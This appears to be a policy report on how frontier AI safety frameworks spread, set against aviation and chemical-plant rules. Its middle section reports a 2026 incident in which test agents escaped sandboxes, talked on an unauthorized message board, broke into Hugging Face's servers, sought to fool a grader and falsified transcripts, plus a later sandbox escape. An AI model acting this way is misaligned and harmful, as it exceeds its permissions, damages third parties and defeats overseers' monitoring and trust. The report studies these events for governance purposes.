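Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's has had nine versions in under three years. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That month the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access.

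At each company, the people who build the models also make the final decisions about them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

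Anthropic's record of its lapses suggests how much a safety framework depends on the company that adopts it. On the page that tracks its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. Few companies would have published such a list. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and in some other rounds it did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It also changed the policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, because teams rushing to test every three months had less time to improve their methods. Anthropic could make that change itself, which an airline could not do after missing an inspection by three days.

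Outside review is new. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sorted possible audits into four levels by how little the auditor must take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, but METR's experience is consistent with their assessment. Anthropic could redact anything confidential from METR's findings and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

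Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speedup would help other companies go faster. This is a reasonable worry, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions. But readers still have to trust METR's reasoning, whereas an engineer can check the reasoning in an NTSB report.

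The law may also not apply to Anthropic's stricter document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements such as SB 53's. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If Calvin is right, a regulator would have the most difficulty enforcing the part of Anthropic's approach that deals with automated R&D, which happens mostly inside the company.

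### The end of the pause pledge

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable faster than it could put safeguards in place (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

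Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated R&D threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case it must match them. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic may delay but does not have to.

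Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Second, governments moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some safeguards for the highest levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

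The argument behind these is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Many outsiders saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot keep. Also, if every developer makes its restraint depend on what the others do, and none can see that clearly, none ever has to stop. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

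Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it had not yet been tested. The company acknowledged that it had put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost and that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in case keeping it became expensive, which is when a pledge matters. However, a promise that a company will probably abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and admitting this in advance is more honest than redefining the thresholds until they never apply.

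Both companies have held back since then. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. The companies chose when to pause and for how long, and they can end the pauses themselves.

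A version of the pledge still exists in Europe. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, commit to continuing with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The companies write the criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge those criteria.

### Why developers want flexibility

Anthropic argues that rules written years ahead would go out of date. Its early policy set specific tests and a safety margin measured in computing power, and it dropped both when research made them outdated. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about law and proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. OSHA gave much the same reason for avoiding detailed specifications in its process safety rule, as did the FAA for not fixing the hours of CRM training.

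But a flexible rule needs someone competent to judge whether a company has met it. British offshore regulation was flexible, but an operator had to persuade a regulator with its safety case before it could start work. Frontier developers have borrowed the term "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those in established industries. In aerospace, the safety case for an engine begins with the design and covers each decision that made the engine safe. Most of the AI versions begin when the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case of this kind can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

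OpenAI's November description partly answers this by including checks during training as well as before release, but it doesn't change who decides. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal from November 2026, objects that developers write their own safeguards with "virtually no oversight". It would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels like those the government publishes for nuclear facilities, and would station outside examiners inside the companies.

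### What drove the spread

By the test applied to the other cases, no trigger accident led to the frameworks. When California enacted SB 53, ten months before the agent break-ins of July 2026, no AI model had caused harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Forecasts of harm, rather than an accident like Cerritos or Pasadena, persuaded developers, some researchers and some legislators, though Congress has still not passed a law.

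In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition for recruits helps spread responsible practices among AI developers. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that candidates may name a practice to please their new employer. He also objects that a company has to race at the frontier to have this influence, which speeds up the others as well. Amodei is an interested party and gives no example that an outsider could check, but the mechanism probably explains some of the spread among companies competing for the same few researchers.

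The evidence of government influence is clearer. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, so OpenAI was under pressure from the government as well as Anthropic when it issued its framework a month later. The Seoul deadline also appears to have worked, even though nobody could enforce it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline at that month's Paris summit.

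The laws drew on frameworks that most of the largest developers already had. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the company policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. So SB 53 mostly wrote into law the existing practice of publishing a framework, and added a penalty for ignoring one. Insurers do not seem to have had any part in this.

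### Proposals at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed the newest voluntary pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which sets out ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, December 4). The White House accord of September is also voluntary, while the proposals in Congress would go further.

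*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. For that reason, Mowshowitz doubts that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing.

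On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Hours later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit, so careful companies would no longer fall behind careless ones. Anthropic had said it dropped the pledge because no such common rule existed.

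OpenAI would measure the limits mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores to help establish a common measure, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

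## The AI agent break-ins of July 2026 and the response

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorization. Frontier safety frameworks had spread without a trigger accident, but this incident could become one if lawmakers name it as a reason for a requirement.

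### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, tells an agent to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters and other protections that its customers' models have. It relied on sandboxes, closed computing environments with restricted network access, to contain the agents.

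The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

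Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's grading program did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

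Investigators disagreed somewhat about what the agents were after. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test's solutions, and OpenAI also called this a primary driver. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects how to prevent a repeat, because guarding answer keys better would help against agents that want the answers but do little about agents that study the scorer.

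OpenAI blamed four habits the models had picked up: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. It found that training had rewarded some of this behavior. Some agents read the message board and left, one after calling the activity "clearly unethical".

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch this before July 11:

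| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
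| July 4 to 5 | An internal service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity again | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
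| July 20 | Login credentials that the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The clearest missed chance seems to have been on June 27, when the responders already knew that agents were using an unauthorized message board but the run continued. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage treated it as a security problem in one service because they did not realize that agents were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these missed signs as its main finding.

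Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and OpenAI took four more days to connect it to its own agents. California later alleged that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation on July 19 and Hugging Face's information confirmed the connection. In either case, the agents had been inside another company's systems eight days before that alert.

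OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). By July 23 it had shut down everything running on the model family mainly responsible and locked up the weights. It missed one little-used version, which it found and shut down on July 29.

### Who investigated

For the first two months, the people who investigated the attack either worked for one of the two companies or were invited by OpenAI. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked METR and Redwood to study the agents' behavior. OpenAI's report and the outside report both came out on August 26. They were 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune (2026).

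Three people wrote the outside report after spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. It invited them back once to clear up their questions and again to give them fuller records after they noted gaps. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything confidential, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text.

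The larger limit was the scope OpenAI set, which excluded the episodes during training in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. METR and Redwood could therefore explain what the agents did, but they could not examine why the company had missed the signs, and the only account of that comes from OpenAI.

The investigators acknowledged two other weaknesses. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, a problem that investigators who depend on invitations will always face. They wrote that this worry had affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, and there is no sign that the worry changed any of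 them.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on at least one point. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both may be right if they were looking at different copies of the records, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who hopes to use such records as evidence after the next incident.

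METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives security practitioners' view that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

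### Other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

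OpenAI also had other incidents. California's lawsuit, which OpenAI disputes, lists a repository of widely used code, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the places OpenAI's agents reached. It also alleges that the agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which fits the case of Australia's Medicare portal, the country's public health insurance website.

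### What the developers changed

OpenAI first changed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in this training for models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI wrote that the security work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

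Before the attack, OpenAI used other AI systems to read the written reasoning of many of its models and flag suspicious plans, but not in these tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other.

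OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this attack in mind, so they would be expected to do well on it. It is less clear how well they would catch a different kind of misbehavior, or agents that wrote less about what they were doing.

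OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with the protections it had left off, its standard instructions and software for customers. They cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If that holds up, the models in the July test were far more dangerous than the versions customers used, yet had fewer safeguards. Testing a model at full strength requires removing some protections, but OpenAI could have kept the monitoring.

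The table sorts the main responses by whether one company acted alone, others joined in, or a government tried to impose a duty:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 19 to 25 | OpenAI ends the test, then all training and use of the model mainly responsible | Voluntary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | Voluntary |
| August 26 | OpenAI sets out its new monitoring and containment rules | Voluntary |
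| August 31 | Anthropic reports halting outside hacking tests and pausing riskier training for several weeks | Voluntary, and similar to OpenAI's |
| September 12 | Anthropic commits to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promises to match it | Copied |
| September 16 | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents | Voluntary |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses most tool-using work with its most capable models, including training | Voluntary |
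| September 28 | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary |
| September 29 | Six company leaders sign an accord with President Trump | Shared, but not enforceable |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | A legal duty only if the state wins |

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of copying. They are outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access, whereas METR had six days. An evaluator already at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board and asked why nobody had stopped the run, depending on what they were allowed to see. Even with access, evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find, as the redactions to METR's October review of Anthropic showed.

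The White House accord, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, has the most signatories. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for regulation later. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Such an accord could still spread a practice, because a company that skipped its audit would have to explain why to the public, but no official could force it to carry one out.

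Staff also pressed the companies for caution in an open letter. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw "a meaningful risk" that fast progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

### What governments did

State officials were the first to act, and by August 4 a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had told OpenAI to preserve all evidence about the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Some officials were still unclear on the facts. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the model, but it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

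On September 9, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking about the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Democrats sent their own questions. The following week, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

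On September 30 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the attack did not prompt the investigation, though it may have widened it or sped it up.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, making California the first state to do so over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew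 to be dangerous in an environment it could not secure.

The state alleges that OpenAI told it about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. Still, OpenAI had promised in September to lean toward disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted letters.

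OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published its own technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested either side's account.

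The penalty may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The injunction California seeks matters more, because it would require OpenAI to test its models safely under a judge's supervision. It would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have reason to read it closely.

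### Did the warning work?

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and there is a fair case that the warning worked. The damage was limited, the company published an unusually detailed account within six weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time. Outside investigators gained early access to a live case, which METR and Redwood called an excellent precedent. The fixes addressed what had gone wrong, including unmonitored tests and alarms that did not reach the right people.

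The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposing view, that nothing binding followed (ARI 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, it and many other organizations welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but wrote that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards set by the government and for mandatory independent audits.

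The September 20 incident gives each side some support. An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company's monitors detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. Detection had improved greatly since July. But less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause such activity within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false. If the allegation is true, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin. California cites the episode in its lawsuit, but the deadline was only a company rule. After the incident, OpenAI imposed its broadest pause, which suggests that it took the failure seriously.

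The voluntary measures also depend on OpenAI staying concerned. It expects other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, but its new rules do not cover them.

No US agency announced that it would require the missing safeguard, as the FAA had after Cerritos. The California and European Union laws that bound developers dated from before the attack. By early December, Congress had not passed any law in response.

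A law could still pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that states may move faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for a compulsory risk-management framework for frontier developers, but the law firm considers the timing uncertain while Trump is in the White House. He has opposed anything that might slow the industry. OSHA took nine months after Pasadena to propose its rule, so five months without a law is weak evidence that none will come.

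If Congress does pass a law on frontier models, the attack on Hugging Face will probably get the credit, though it may deserve only part of it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on frontier models in June, a month before the break-in. A law that grew out of his bill would resemble the FAA's rule on ground proximity warnings, which the agency had proposed before the crash that many people think led to the rule.

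## How the speeds compare and what drove each change

Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. The table below gives the five dates for every practice, including the ground proximity warning system (GPWS). Where sources give several dates, it uses those of the earliest guide, the earliest legal requirement and the last deadline. The AI row uses California's law.

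| Practice | First workable form | First regular use | Published guide | Legal requirement | Last deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPWS | 1969 | Early 1970s | 1974 | December 1974 | December 1975 |
| TCAS II | 1974 | 1987, in trials | September 1983 | December 1987 | December 1993 |
| CRM, larger airlines | Late 1970s | 1979 to 1981 | By October 1990 | December 1995 | March 1999 |
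| HAZOP | 1964 to 1968 | About 1968 | 1977 | None | None |
| PSM | Undated | 1985 to 1989 | By 1990 | November 1990 | May 1997 |
| Frontier safety frameworks | September 2023 | 2024 | May 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |

The intervals between these dates are:

| Practice | First workable form to requirement | First regular use to requirement | Requirement to last deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
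| GPWS | 5 to 6 years | Under 5 years | 1 year |
| TCAS II | 13 to 14 years | 9 months | 6 years |
| CRM, larger airlines | 16 to 18 years | 14 to 17 years | 3 years 3 months |
| PSM | Unknown | 1 to 5 years | 6 years 6 months |
| Frontier safety frameworks | 2 years | 9 to 21 months | 3 months |

AI frameworks went from first workable form to law fastest, in two years. TCAS probably went from first regular use to law fastest, in nine months, but only because hardly any airline used it before Congress required it. The short interval is therefore a sign of how slowly TCAS had spread.

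The TCAS figures depend even more on the starting point. The final deadline came 37½ years after the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, 12½ years after the FAA chose the design in June 1981, and a little over seven years after the Cerritos collision. The longest figure includes 25 years in which nobody had a design that worked in crowded airspace. It also leaves out other changes that followed the 1956 collision. Mozdzanowska and Hansman report in *Crisis Events as a Catalyst for Change* that the government responded by hiring 1,400 controllers and putting all flights above 18,000 feet under radar control.

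For AI, the end date is the uncertain one. California's duty began just over 27 months after Anthropic's first policy, but it comes from a single state. New York's will begin 39 months after that policy, and there is no federal duty.

California also required much less work. Developers had to publish a document and follow it, with three months to prepare. OSHA gave chemical plants the same three months for most of their process safety duties but up to five years for the hazard analyses, and airlines had to fit equipment to every large aircraft. AI developers had nothing to install, which explains much of AI's lead in the last column.

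### Speed against the technology

Delay in adopting a safety rule does less harm if the technology changes slowly. Airliners flew no faster in 1993 than when Piedmont first tested TCAS in 1981, so the system's 25-second warning was as useful at the final deadline as in the first trial.

AI models changed far more in a shorter time. METR measures them by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still among the strongest models when Anthropic published its first policy that September. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was among the strongest when California's duty began. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320:

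number of doublings = log₂(320 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 6.5

That is one doubling about every five months. In March 2026 METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, a correction that *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explains. A 20% cut would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, or 6.2 doublings. Models could manage a few minutes of work when the policy was first written, and four or five hours by the time it became a legal duty.

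METR's time horizon is based mostly on software tasks with a clear result, and it uses a 50% success rate, which is well short of reliable. It does not measure whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, or what hundreds of agents do when they cooperate. A doubling of the horizon does not mean that the danger has doubled. Aviation has no equivalent number, so nobody can calculate how many years of TCAS delay correspond to one month of delay for AI.

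The horizon is still useful for judging how often the rules need revising. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months, which is slightly more often than the horizon doubled. California requires developers to review their frameworks once a year, and at the 2023 to 2025 pace the horizon would grow about fivefold between reviews.

### From accident to official action

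Federal officials moved at almost the same pace after Cerritos and after Pasadena:

| Step | Cerritos collision, August 31, 1986 | Pasadena explosion, October 23, 1989 | Hugging Face attack, July 11 to 13, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency proposes a rule | 12 months | 9 months | Not by early December |
| Congress passes a law | 16 months | 13 months | Not by early December |
| Agency issues the final rule | 28 months | 28 months | |
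| Last deadline | 7 years 4 months | 7 years 7 months | |

After five months, neither the FAA nor OSHA had proposed a rule, although the FAA had already promised to. If a federal agency issued a final rule on AI at the same pace, it would appear in November 2028. By then, at the earlier rate, the time horizon would have doubled between five and six times since the attack.

Members of Congress were quicker to introduce bills. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring large developers to keep the ability to stop their systems,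 and a developer that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill fits the accident poorly. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so it might not have counted. OpenAI could also already stop its models, but it noticed too late that it needed to.

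A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to addressing what went wrong. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, which grew out of Jay Obernolte's June draft, and to have a committee take it up in September. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, circulated a new outline on November 19, but the revised text had not appeared by November 26.

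A third bill may owe little to the attack. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. The sources were anonymous, and senators might have paid less attention to a resignation in a year without break-ins, but the account suggests that an insider's warning can move lawmakers too.

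### Whether accidents drive standards

People often observe that crises lead to new regulation, and *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites a large literature on the subject. The strongest evidence for this comes from aviation. In *System Transition*, her MIT doctoral thesis, Mozdzanowska (2008) studied 27 attempts to change the US air transportation system. She found that the safety changes came mostly after accidents, because a crash makes the public worry about a problem specialists already knew about, which puts officials under pressure to act.

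Pressure for change fades after an accident, and Mozdzanowska concludes that an accident opens a short period in which change is possible. Of the nine New York Times articles she lists about the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974, five appeared on December 2 and 3, two more by the middle of the month, and the last two about a year later. She also searched the newspaper's front pages from 1940 to 2003 and found that crashes of American airliners in the United States got the most coverage, especially if someone well known was aboard.

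Public attention to AI seems to have lasted longer. In November, four months after the attack, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills.

Mozdzanowska's evidence has two weaknesses. Her table of accidents and results pairs Flight 514 with the GPWS mandate, although the FAA had proposed the mandate before the crash. More seriously, a study that begins with changes and looks back for accidents will find many, but it can't show how many other accidents led to no change.

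Lutte and Bowen avoided that problem by starting from the accidents. Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, took all six crashes between 1988 and 1999 in which an American scheduled airliner lost 100 or more people. They built an index of FAA activity from new rules, inspections and penalties, weighted by how much industry experts thought each improved safety, and compared the 12 months before each crash with the 12 months after:

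| Crash | Place | Change in FAA activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | −11.5% |
| United 232, 1989 | Iowa | +29.6% |
| USAir 427, 1994 | Pennsylvania | +4.9% |
| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | Florida | +267.6% |
| TWA 800, 1996 | New York | +45.2% |

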